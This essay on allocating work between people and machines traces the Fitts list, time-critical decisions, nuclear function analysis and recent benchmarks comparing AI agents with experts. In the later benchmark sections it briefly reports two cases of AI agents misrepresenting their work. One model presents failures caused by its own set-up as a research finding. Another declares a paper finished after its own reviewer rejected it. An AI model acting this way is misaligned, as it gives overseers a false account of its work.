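# Dividing work between people and machines by comparative strength, and where the division fails when time is short

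## The principle of giving each task to whoever does it better

Function allocation is the part of system design in which engineers and managers decide which work goes to people, which to machines and which to both. A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, described without saying who or what does it. "Keep aircraft a safe distance apart" is a function, but "the controller watches the radar screen" is not, because it already assigns the work to a person. Function allocation belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, and it arises wherever people and machines share a job, such as in a cockpit, a power station or an office.

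The best-known way to divide work between people and machines is to compare how well each performs a function under the same conditions and give it to whichever does it better. This method, allocation by comparative strength, goes back to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report by Fitts, Frick and colleagues. Most writing on the subject still begins with that report.

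### The 1951 report

The question of how to divide work between people and machines arose in air traffic control because aircraft from many places had to land on the same runway. Around 1950, controllers held waiting planes in stacks near the airport and moved them one layer at a time, with delays that occasionally reached several hours. The Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body, was planning equipment to replace this system, and some people expected the replacement to be fully automatic. To decide what to build, the Board needed some idea of what the people in the system would do.

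So the Board paid for a study, led by Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, with nine other psychologists from university and government laboratories. They interviewed controllers, visited control centres and spent ten days in August 1950 planning and writing together. More than 25 outside specialists contributed to the drafts or criticised them. Fitts already had reason to think that human limits mattered. In 1948 he and a colleague had studied the Berlin Airlift and concluded that the pilots' inability to keep the three- or four-minute gaps at which they had taken off limited traffic more than the radar did. In the foreword, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee overseeing the project, gave the broader reason that engineers who designed machines and scientists who studied their operators had worked almost entirely apart. Some of the resulting equipment, he wrote, overtaxed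 the people who had to use it.

Fitts and colleagues described four roles that people might play in a future system. People might only build and maintain fully automatic machinery, monitor automatic machinery, perform a few critical functions while semi-automatic machinery did the rest, or keep most of the critical work with help from better computers and displays. To choose among these roles, the group asked what people and machines each generally do better. They produced eleven statements, six favouring people and five favouring machines, which later writers named the Fitts list.

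| Better performer in 1951 | Function | Reason or example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | The eye can pick out a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night |
| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Drivers recognise their own car from any angle, in any light, under any amount of dust |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | A person tries many solutions to one problem; a machine tries only those its designer planned for |
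| People | Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part when it matters | People tie new facts to what they already know and can retrieve them years later |
| People | Reasoning inductively, from many observations to a new principle | Nobody had built a machine that could do it |
| People | Exercising judgment | An experienced controller draws on similar emergencies to handle one that matches none of them exactly |
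| Machines | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely | A person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control, even in ideal conditions |
| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines make fewer errors at these and do not get bored |
| Machines | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely | People have trouble clearing one task's data from their minds before the next |
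| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | A machine can work through every deduction from a set of postulates, once people have supplied the postulates |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | A person can attend effectively to only one difficult problem at a time |

The eleven statements rest on different kinds of evidence. Physiologists and psychologists had measured the limits of sight and hearing thoroughly. For reaction time, the report could cite an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see either their instruments or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a movement when they had only instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. The group admitted that other statements were "little better than informed opinions". The list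 is mostly a summary of expert judgment, not a set of results from people and machines performing the same task side by side. The first of the report's nine research recommendations was for the Board to support research that would make such comparisons possible.

Readers still drew a rule from the list. Taken literally, according to de Winter and Dodou (2011) in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, the rule is to automate every function that a machine performs better and assign all the others to the human operator. The operator therefore receives functions by default, including ones that neither the person nor the machine performs well.

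The 1951 group's claims were more cautious than the rule. The group compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". It also named considerations that a comparison of performance leaves out, such as the cost of equipment, the time needed to train operators and the possibility that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose skill at manual control. By 2011, as de Winter and Dodou noted, machine learning had enabled computers to reason inductively, and computers could beat people at recognising faces under some circumstances. Since then, machines have overtaken people in more of the abilities that the list credited to humans.

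Fitts himself came to dislike his list. In a 1962 paper he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list", and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". An argument in the same paper partly explains why. Fitts reasoned that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, which engineers could presumably use to build a machine that performed it as well or better. On this view, the human column lists functions that psychologists do not yet fully understand, and nobody should treat them as permanent human strengths. Critics and defenders have argued over the list for decades, and designers have kept using it.

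### Where a thinking person's hours go

Nine years after the report, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had turned to computing, approached the same division differently in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by asking how people doing technical work spend their time. He could find no study of this, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of his own working hours.

He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them, and when the graphs were ready he saw the relation at once. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two of the experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. Converting the figures to a common form took him several hours, and reading off the answer took a few seconds.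 He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

Licklider recorded only his own work, so the figure of 85 per cent does not measure technical work in general. He knew the sample was inadequate, and he hoped his own pattern was not typical but feared that it was. His record still supports the observation that the laborious part of a problem can be different from the difficult part, so a machine could take over the first without being any good at the second.

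Licklider proposed dividing the work along that line. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which no program had a routine. Between human decisions, computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test the models against data, calculate, simulate and draw the graphs. Like the 1951 group, he did not expect the arrangement to last. He thought machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what it does, and allowed about fifteen years for the partnership before then, though he added that it might be ten or five hundred.

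### The working version

In the common version of the principle, people take the complex problems that have no time pressure, and machines take the time-consuming work. Neither Fitts nor Licklider put it in those words, but most of the reasons for it come from Fitts's list and Licklider's record of how he spent his time.

If Licklider's proportion holds, a specialist who works 40 hours a week spends 34 on preparation and 6 on judgment. If a machine did all of the preparation, the specialist could make between six and seven times as many judgments in the same week. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the specialist never needs to check the machine's work. If every 6 hours of judgment required 10 hours of checking, the specialist could make two and a half times as many judgments, which is still a good reason to give the preparation to the machine.

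People are also flexible, and for most of this history machines were not. De Winter and Dodou quote two short forms of the Fitts list that make this distinction. Nehemiah Jordan, one of the list's early critics, wrote in 1963 that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but entirely inflexible. In 1997 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied automation, proposed leaving the big picture to people and the details to the computer. Complex problems often require somebody to notice that the usual procedure does not fit, and both short forms assign such problems to people.

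Machines don't tire. Fitts and colleagues pointed to experiments in which people who had to watch for long stretches with little to do became inattentive and bored and sometimes fell asleep. A machine performs the thousandth calculation the same way as the first. In long, repetitive work, that consistency can matter more than speed, because one lapse may spoil all the later work that depends on it.

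The principle has a condition about time pressure because people can be good at a task without being quick at it. Licklider wrote that people can do many things "readily and well, though not rapidly" that are difficult or impossible for computers.

### Work that takes long and decisions that cannot wait

"Time" has two senses in the working version. Time-consuming work takes many hours but can wait. In Licklider's six speech experiments, for example, the conversion took him most of a day's work, but he could have finished it the following week without harm. A time-critical decision loses its value if it comes after a deadline set by events. An air traffic controller who notices two aircraft on course to collide needs only a few seconds to choose an instruction and a few words to give it, but must do so while the aircraft still have time to avoid each other.

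The first sense concerns how much labour a job takes, and the second concerns when its result stops being useful. A fast machine helps with both, but a machine that saves labour may still miss a deadline. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer of the late 1950s. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer. The battle would be over before the second step.

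People can hurry, but when they decide faster, they tend to be wrong more often. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration of it in choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and had them press a button to indicate the longer or the shorter one. Henmon sorted the answers by how long each had taken and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy. Researchers have since found the trade-off in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

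The leading explanation is that a decision-maker collects evidence piece by piece, keeps a running estimate of the odds and commits once the odds pass some threshold. Each piece is noisy, so a few misleading ones at the start can trigger the wrong choice if the threshold is low. A higher threshold gives the noise time to average out. The mathematician Abraham Wald worked out the statistics of this kind of sampling. Someone who starts from even odds and commits at 3 to 1 will be wrong about one time in four, while holding out for 19 to 1 reduces that to about one in twenty. If *e* is the error rate, the average number of pieces needed is roughly proportional to (1 − 2*e*) × ln((1 − *e*)/*e*), which is 0.55 in the first case and 2.65 in the second, so the more careful decision takes nearly five times as much evidence.

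A later rival theory, that hurried people guess more often rather than decide less carefully, seems only partly right. People do guess when a task is easy and the deadline very tight. But in an experiment that Heitz describes, where people judged which of two rectangles was longer, accuracy on the hard comparisons still varied with the time taken after the experimenter excluded answers that looked like guesses.

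*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment closer to professional work than judging lines and rectangles. In it, 109 final-year medical students and practising clinicians answered 16 clinical questions, first from their own knowledge and then with a search engine for medical literature, with a limit of 3, 6 or 9 minutes of searching per question. After each question they rated whether they had had enough time. With the search engine, correct answers rose from 36 to 65 per cent where participants felt little time pressure, but only from 31 to 41 per cent where they felt a lot. Under high pressure they also more often changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

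Those figures probably overstate the effect of the time limits. The researchers assigned the limits at random, but they sorted the answers by how rushed people said they felt, and a hard question can make people both feel rushed and answer wrongly. Other results with doctors are mixed. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* includes an experiment in which researchers made some of 42 physicians feel that they were falling behind. Those physicians answered faster and diagnosed less accurately, but two other studies did not find the same effect. The results may differ because a shorter limit does no harm if it still leaves enough time to gather the evidence a case requires. The threshold account would predict this, though these studies did not test it.

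Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* that hasty decisions are often poor, but accurate ones are ineffective if they take too long. A person can take more time to be accurate when a problem can wait, but in a time-critical decision events limit the time available, and the person has to accept whatever accuracy that time allows.

### Problems that are both complex and urgent

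The working version does not cover problems that are both complex and urgent. It gives people complex problems only when there is no time pressure, and it gives machines work that is long, which an urgent decision need not be. The Fitts list does not settle such cases either. An emergency in the air calls for improvisation and judgment, which it lists as human strengths, and for a quick response, which it lists as a machine strength. De Winter and Dodou, who defend the list, say that it does not model working under time pressure. The 1951 group saw part of the difficulty and warned against assuming that a person could take over when a complex automatic machine broke down.

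Licklider thought a company president had little need to work directly with a computer, because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences. A military commander, however, could not safely count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. Licklider suggested speeding up the exchange between commander and computer by letting them communicate by speech. This shortens the preparation but leaves the judgment with the commander, which assumes that a person is still the better judge when only minutes are left. A comparison made without a deadline cannot establish that, because someone who outperforms a machine when given an hour to think may do worse than the same machine when given one minute. A designer who knows only the first result will still give the job to the person when time is short.

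## Listing the functions and how long each can wait

Before deciding whether a person or a machine should perform each function, a designer needs to know which functions have deadlines. Engineers find this out through function analysis, in which they break a job into its functions, describe each one and record how long it can wait.

The nuclear industry has a well-documented procedure for this. When a company applies to build or modify a reactor in the United States, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use the agency's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) to review how the company divided the work between operators and automatic equipment. A forerunner, *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (NUREG/CR-3331; Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983), gives designers a more detailed, step-by-step method for making the decision.

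### From goals to functions

Analysts start with the goals of the whole system and work downwards. A nuclear plant's two goals are to protect the public and to generate power. Protecting the public requires several functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the reactor. As an example, NRC traces heat removal down to a single valve. One process that removes heat is "feed and bleed", in which fresh water enters the cooling system while hot water or steam leaves it. That process needs a pressure relief system, which includes the valve. Analysts reach specific equipment and human actions only near the bottom.

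For each high-level function, the applicant states its purpose and the signs that it is needed, available, operating, achieving its purpose and can be stopped. Rough descriptions such as "high" or "low" are enough at this stage. The time available for a function starts when a person or machine could first detect the sign that it is needed.

Pulliam and colleagues define a function by what it produces. The product can be material, as in "produce steam", or information, as in "keep the grid dispatcher informed". Neither phrase specifies whether a person or a machine does the work. Some systems theorists go further and advise designers not to think about any solution until the list is complete. Pulliam and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people can imagine future equipment only by adapting what they already know. They let designers assume a general engineering approach early on,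 as long as the designers don't commit to particular equipment.

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review of 123 sources by NRC staff, gives a newer reason to leave out the performer. In some reactor designs, neither a person nor a machine performs certain safety functions. When a steam generator tube breaks, for example, the reactor normally shuts down automatically and an operator isolates the damaged generator, while natural circulation carries cooling water past the fuel. A list of operators' and computers' tasks would omit the cooling. The review therefore recommends starting with all the actions the plant needs, without assuming who or what performs them.

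Next, the analysts consider what each part of the plant must do in each of the plant's states. Pulliam and colleagues use a grid with subsystems along one side and states along the other. The states include normal running, transitions between states, and failures. The turbine has no role during a shutdown, so the analysts cross out those cells. Their example divides heat removal into three functions: normal operation, operation with one steam generator isolated, and emergency cooling. An emergency may allow far less time to remove heat, so someone who listed only the normal state could record the wrong deadline.

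Designers have to judge how finely to divide the work. Pulliam and colleagues tell them to test each function by looking for an engineering solution, an allocation and a workable arrangement for the staff. If one part of the function needs different treatment from the rest, the designers split it and try again. Two competent teams may produce different lists, and both may work. The method relies on a panel of engineers, human factors specialists and experienced operators because too many variables interact for a simple rule to work.

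### What to record about each function

Seven entries for each function are enough to show whether it has a deadline and how much depends on meeting it: the time available, the time required, how often the function arises, how complex it is, how certain the information is, how serious an error would be, and whether the action can be undone.

The time available for an action depends on events, while the time required depends on the performer. For important actions by operators, the NRC expects applicants to work out the time available from an analysis of how the plant would behave during the accident. To estimate the time required, applicants list the steps in order, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking that a valve is open and starting a pump, and estimate how long each takes. They also include the time operators need to diagnose the problem and, where the crew is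 too small, the time to call in more people. The steps may use only alarms and controls that would still work in that accident. Applicants then add a margin. Estimates can come from interviews, operating records, mock-ups or expert panels, although measured response times are better where they exist.

People and machines need different amounts of time for the same function, so the list needs a separate figure for each candidate. NRC's detailed time analysis comes after allocation and covers actions already assigned to people. It can expose a bad choice, but by then other parts of the design may depend on that choice. Pulliam and colleagues have designers consider earlier whether the response time is critical. Even a rough estimate can settle the clearest cases. In NRC's example, an action must follow within seconds of a pump shutting down. Operators are unlikely to notice the shutdown and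 act that quickly, so the function should probably be automated.

Pulliam and colleagues suggest judging complexity by whether several quantities interact, whether the work involves difficult judgments or a large memory, and whether chance affects the outcome. Frequency should include when cases arrive as well as how many there are, since ten cases spread over a day make different demands from ten in one hour. Certainty of information means how complete and reliable the evidence will be when somebody has to decide, which may be much worse than it looks afterwards.

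The list needs separate entries for how much harm an error would do and whether it can be undone, because a serious mistake may be easy to reverse if somebody notices it soon enough, while a small one may be permanent. Reversibility also affects the deadline. If an action can be undone, the person or machine can act on a quick judgment and check it later; otherwise all the checking must be done beforehand, within the time available.

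The list should rate people and machines separately on each function, because a low score for people does not imply a high score for machines. Pulliam and colleagues did this in 1983. They thought that both could sort objects by size at low speed very well, and that neither was well suited to weighing several values against one another. Under the literal rule that readers drew from the Fitts list, weighing values would go to a person by default. Pulliam and colleagues would reconsider the design of any function that both do unacceptably.

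### Time, certainty and complexity together

*Systemic Oversimplification Limits the Potential for Human-AI Partnership* (Metcalfe and colleagues, 2021) combines three of these entries into a framework that maps human capability by the time available, the certainty of the information and the complexity of the problem. The maps discourage designers from treating "judgment" as one ability that a person either has or lacks, because how well someone judges can vary with all three.

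Metcalfe and colleagues argue that allocating work by strengths succeeds for simple, well-structured tasks and fails for complex ones. When a post office sorts parcels, reading the address and moving the parcel are separate steps, so a manager can compare people and machines on each step and assign it to whichever does it better. In complex work, giving one part to a machine can change how well a person does another.

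Pulliam and colleagues describe such a case in the control room. Operators who run a plant themselves keep an up-to-date mental picture of its condition, which they use to diagnose faults. A machine that takes over part of the control may do that part better, but the operators lose some of the activity that kept their picture current. Comparing people and machines on each part separately would show the machine's improvement but not the operators' loss.

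The framework's second claim is that more time and information do not always help people with complex problems. This seems to conflict with the threshold account of decision-making, in which more evidence brings fewer errors, but that account assumes that the possible answers are known and that each new piece of evidence helps to choose between them. In a complex medical case, another test may contradict the earlier ones or suggest a disease that nobody had considered. Some clinicians in van der Vegt's experiment went from a right answer to a wrong one after searching. Designers therefore cannot treat a long time available as evidence that a person will get the answer right.

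The maps are theoretical, so a designer can use them to sort functions but not to predict a person's accuracy. Some of the group's statements about what AI cannot do are out of date, as are parts of the Fitts list. The three dimensions have dated less because they describe the work, so a hospital can still sort its cases by urgency after replacing all its machines.

### An imaging department

Suppose a hospital imaging department wants to divide its work between specialists and software. It begins with four functions and makes the estimates below. The department and its figures are invented and are not a guide to clinical practice.

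| | Screening scans | Complex case reviews | Suspected strokes | Report drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Decide whether a routine scan needs follow-up | Settle an uncertain diagnosis | Decide whether a scan shows a stroke that needs immediate treatment | Turn settled findings into a written draft |
| Time available | 14 days | 5 days | 20 minutes after the scan | 24 hours |
| Time required by a specialist | 5 minutes | Usually 1 hour, at worst 3 | Usually 10 minutes, but 25 if the specialist is at home | 5 minutes |
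| How often | 200 a day | 4 a day | 3 a day, at any hour | 207 a day |
| Complexity | Low | High | High | Low |
| Certainty of information | High, with standard images | Mixed, as earlier tests may conflict | Low, as nobody may know when the symptoms began | High, as the findings are settled |
| Cost of an error | A missed disease or a needless recall | The wrong treatment | Death or lasting disability | A misleading report |
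| Can it be undone? | Often, at a recall or the next screening | Usually, until treatment starts | No | Yes, until the report goes out |

The four functions usually take about 38 hours of specialists' work a day. Screening and drafting account for 34 of those hours, and both can wait until at least the next day. Strokes take half an hour, little more than 1 per cent of the total, so a manager who looked only at hours would hardly notice them.

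The complex reviews and the suspected strokes need similar skill. In both, a specialist has to recognise faint signs in an image and weigh them against what is known about the patient. Under the Fitts list, both would count as judgment and go to a person. But a complex review can wait five days, 360 times longer than the 20 minutes available for a suspected stroke. Even a three-hour review fits easily into five days, and the specialist can consult a colleague, request another scan or come back to the case in the morning. A specialist called at home about a stroke needs 25 minutes, so even the most accurate reader in the hospital would answer too late.

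If the department had recorded only the skill and complexity of each function, these two would have looked alike and probably received the same allocation.

### Mistakes that hide a deadline

A common mistake is to define functions too broadly. The department might have combined its first three functions into one called "interpret scans". That function would arise 207 times a day and take about six minutes on average, and almost 99 per cent of the cases could wait for days. Anyone filling in the time available would probably write "days", and the list would no longer show that stroke scans are urgent.

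Complex reviews may also need dividing. As in Licklider's working day, much of the hour may go on finding earlier scans and putting them into comparable form, which needs different treatment from the diagnosis. Reviews should not be divided too finely, though, because each division adds a handoff between performers. Pulliam and colleagues advise designers to group closely related work and keep the number of functions down.

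Even when the functions are well chosen, average durations can hide how little time some cases leave. If a specialist takes 10 minutes to read a stroke scan and two patients arrive together, the second result comes at 20 minutes. When only 20 minutes are available, that leaves no margin. The time available also varies, since some patients reach the scanner later in their illness than others. It is safer to compare the longest time required with the shortest time available.

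A designer can't plan for every coincidence and has to decide how rare a case the system should handle. Pulliam and colleagues help with this by having analysts identify which failures will happen often and which would be dangerous or expensive. For example, a rare delay in drafting a report may be tolerable when an equally rare delay in reading a stroke scan is not.

The department's table omits hand-offs, which are easy to overlook. A person or a machine has to send the images to the specialist and the result to the doctor treating the patient. If sending the images takes 3 minutes and sending the result takes 4, the usual stroke case needs 17 minutes instead of 10, and a case with the specialist at home needs 32.

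A missing hand-off can also leave people and machines working from different information. Pulliam and colleagues describe an automatic device that keeps the coolant at a set level. When a small leak begins, the device replaces the lost coolant from the reserves, and the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. The operator then calls for more water from the reserves, which are already empty. The device kept the level steady for as long as it could, and the operator's response is reasonable, but the design includes no function for telling the operator that the reserves are falling.

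The NRC also expects applicants to count the work that automation creates for people, which includes monitoring the equipment, detecting its failures and taking manual control. If the imaging department gives its screening scans to software, somebody will have to notice when the software fails. The list needs a separate entry for that function, showing how much time is available to do it.

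## Comparing people and machines on the same work

Once a designer knows what each function involves and how long it can wait, they need to find out whether a person or a machine does it better. The 1951 group mostly had to rely on expert opinion. A designer today can often give the same work to both and score the results, but the outcome can depend on test conditions such as the time allowed. A machine that is far ahead of people after two hours may be far behind them after 32 hours.

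### Making the comparison fair

The test cases should come from the function itself, because a machine's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular job. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, so a company that used the overall index to choose a model for writing software would have picked the weaker one.

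In a fair comparison, people and machines also have the same information and the same help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models could pick the better of two proposals for research on AI safety. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, while the estimated agreement among the researchers was 77 per cent. But the researchers had talked through their disagreements and revised their scores, and the models had no chance to do the same. A reply to a reader in the paper's online discussion confirmed this. Some of the 17-point gap may therefore come from the researchers' conversations with each other rather than from better judgment.

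Another difficulty is that the test treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers people wrote in the same fields, and found that the agents fell well short. A machine that proposed a better direction than anyone in the field had thought of would score badly on such a test. Where possible, it is safer to score both people and machines against what actually happened, such as whether a patient turned out to have the disease.

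The person and the machine should both know the time limit before they start. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, notes in a review of ability measures that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. A score taken one hour into an eight-hour attempt is therefore not the same as a score under a one-hour limit. Machines may also fail to use the time they have. In one of the two projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The tester can prompt an agent to keep going, but the result then applies only if somebody will also prompt it in daily use.

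When comparing a person and a machine on a time-critical decision, the designer should give both the same number of minutes, because events set the deadline. For time-consuming work that can wait, giving both the same amount of money may be a better basis, since a slower but cheaper performer can start earlier.

The test should also use the current version of the machine. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard. The best result rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A manager relying on the earlier figure would have underestimated the newer agents' completion rate by a factor of about six.

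Finally, the score should weight errors by the harm they do. Suppose the imaging department tests a specialist and a program on 1,000 screening scans, ten of which show a disease. The specialist misses two of the ten and recalls 40 healthy people, while the program misses one and recalls 80. The specialist makes 42 errors and the program 81. But if a missed disease does as much harm as 50 needless recalls, the specialist's errors add up to 140 and the program's to 130, so the program does less harm. If a miss does only as much harm as 30 recalls, the totals are 100 and 110, and the specialist does less harm. The department should choose the weight before it sees the results, because afterwards it may pick one that favours whichever of the two it already prefers.

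### How a longer limit reversed the result

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster on graphics processors. The tasks are open-ended, and better solutions earn higher scores. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts. It also gave the tasks to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan steps, run code and react to the results.

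With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts narrowly led, and with 32 they scored about twice as high as the agents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the results at two and 32 hours among its evidence that people keep an advantage in long work. Someone who tested only one of these two limits would have given the work to agents or to people depending on the limit.

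However, nobody worked on a task for 32 hours. For that budget, METR pooled separate attempts by several experts and counted the best. Different experts probably try more varied approaches than repeated runs of one AI model. Part of the human lead may have come from that variety rather than from what one person can do with more time.

METR (2026) has since explained the reversal with what it calls an apple-picking model. An agent quickly finds the improvements it can find and then runs out, while people are slower but can find more. Suppose an agent can find ten improvements to a program and finds eight of them in the first two hours, while a person finds one every hour. After two hours, the agent leads 8 to 2. If it finds the other two by the tenth hour, they are tied, and after 20 hours the person leads 20 to 10. A second run of the agent would add little, because it would mostly find the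 same ten.

METR also proposed a way to measure the budget at which people overtake agents. If *s*ₐ(*x*) is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and *s*ₕ(*x*) is the person's, the "expenditure horizon" is the largest *x* at which *s*ₐ(*x*) is at least as high as *s*ₕ(*x*). The measure assumes that the curves cross only once, with the agent ahead at smaller budgets and the person ahead at larger ones. It has no finite value if the agent is ahead at every budget.

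METR tested this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of how long past improvements had taken. On that assumption, Claude Opus 4.8 matched people up to about $3,300 and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300. If a 1 per cent gain cost people only $1,000, these horizons would shrink to $120 and $160 respectively, and if it cost $10,000, they would grow to $14,400 and $9,400. The horizon therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of human effort. METR also had to measure the agents' solutions again because some apparent gains were random variation, and it found that two older models had achieved no gain.

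### Comparisons since RE-Bench

People still overtake machines in some long tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied programming contests in which contestants spend days improving their solutions. In the one contest where people and agents could be compared by elapsed time, the two agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while people kept improving over the following days and the top ten eventually overtook both. The top ten are much better than most people, so an employer deciding whether to use an agent should compare it with the staff who would otherwise do the work.

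Jaffe and Sherburn (*TasteVal*, 2026) found a different result with newer models. They compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks to try to measure skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results separately from skill at writing code. Each expert or model described experiments in words, and a separate AI program wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The researchers used the same program for every expert and model, and did not tell it whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

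Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two experts tried each task after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the subject, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt as the standard. They compared how much processor time the experts and the models needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

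This comparison meets most of the conditions for a fair test, and its standard favours people because it compares the best expert attempt on each task with the average of a model's runs. Jaffe and Sherburn counted only processor time, which thinking between experiments did not use, so the result does not show that Opus 5.5 would beat an expert to a deadline. The tasks also had clear scores that took only minutes to compute, which much research lacks. Still, the work was complex and there were days to do it in, and experts in RE-Bench had been ahead under those conditions.

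Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would rise sixteenfold in a year. METR tested only older models in its training contest, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, so the crossing point METR measured may already have moved.

The time limit can also change which machine is best. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on 26 engineering tasks at several fractions of a full time limit. OpenAI's Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to one-eighth of the full time. The two were level at one-quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. A designer who picks the best machine at one time limit and compares it with a person at another may be testing the wrong machine.

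The kind of work that suits a machine can change with the time allowed. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write data for training another model, Kimi K3's overall score rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with 180 minutes. Which of the three groups of tasks it did best on also changed.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 research submissions by nine agents and found no sign that longer runs produced better submissions. But the agents chose how long to work, and the slowest were also among the weakest, so this finding does not show whether giving the same agent a longer limit would improve its work.

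### Do complex problems that can wait belong to people?

In the common version of the principle, people take the complex problems that have no time pressure. Mathematical research is a clear example, and in 2026 AI systems settled several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the Erdős unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had expected this maximum to grow only slightly faster than *n*. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for about 80 years without a deadline, so a shortage of time does not explain why the model disproved the conjecture before they did.

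Ordinary office work has proved harder for AI in some respects. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff graded the output by the standards they apply to one another. The two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November Epoch tested newer models, and none of the six met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

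The failures were often due to poor judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a designer given the same task made a clean one.

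Epoch's result slightly understates how well Fable 5.1 does the whole job. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once a machine can do them will always make the machine look worse than it is across the whole job.

How easily people can check an answer plausibly explains the contrast with mathematics. A solver who can recognise a correct proof can make many attempts and discard the failures. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 60 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. An employer who receives only one draft, and wants it to be usable, does not benefit from repeated attempts in this way.

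METR describes a measure called cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At $10 an attempt and a 5 per cent chance, each success costs $200 on average. If an expert must also check every attempt, at $100 each, that rises to $2,200. A computer can check some mathematical proofs and many programs for very little money, but not a research plan or a chart.

*TasteVal* includes a small test of this idea. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to work out whether they were making progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had the scoring method, so they might also have done worse without it. The drop fits the difference between the mathematics and Epoch's work, but it is not strong evidence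 by itself.

*TasteVal* gives little reason to reserve work that needs original ideas for people. An AI model classified 540 of the solutions that models had submitted and found none that contained a truly new component. The experts' solutions had none either, and 72 per cent of theirs combined existing methods. The best experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. They first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

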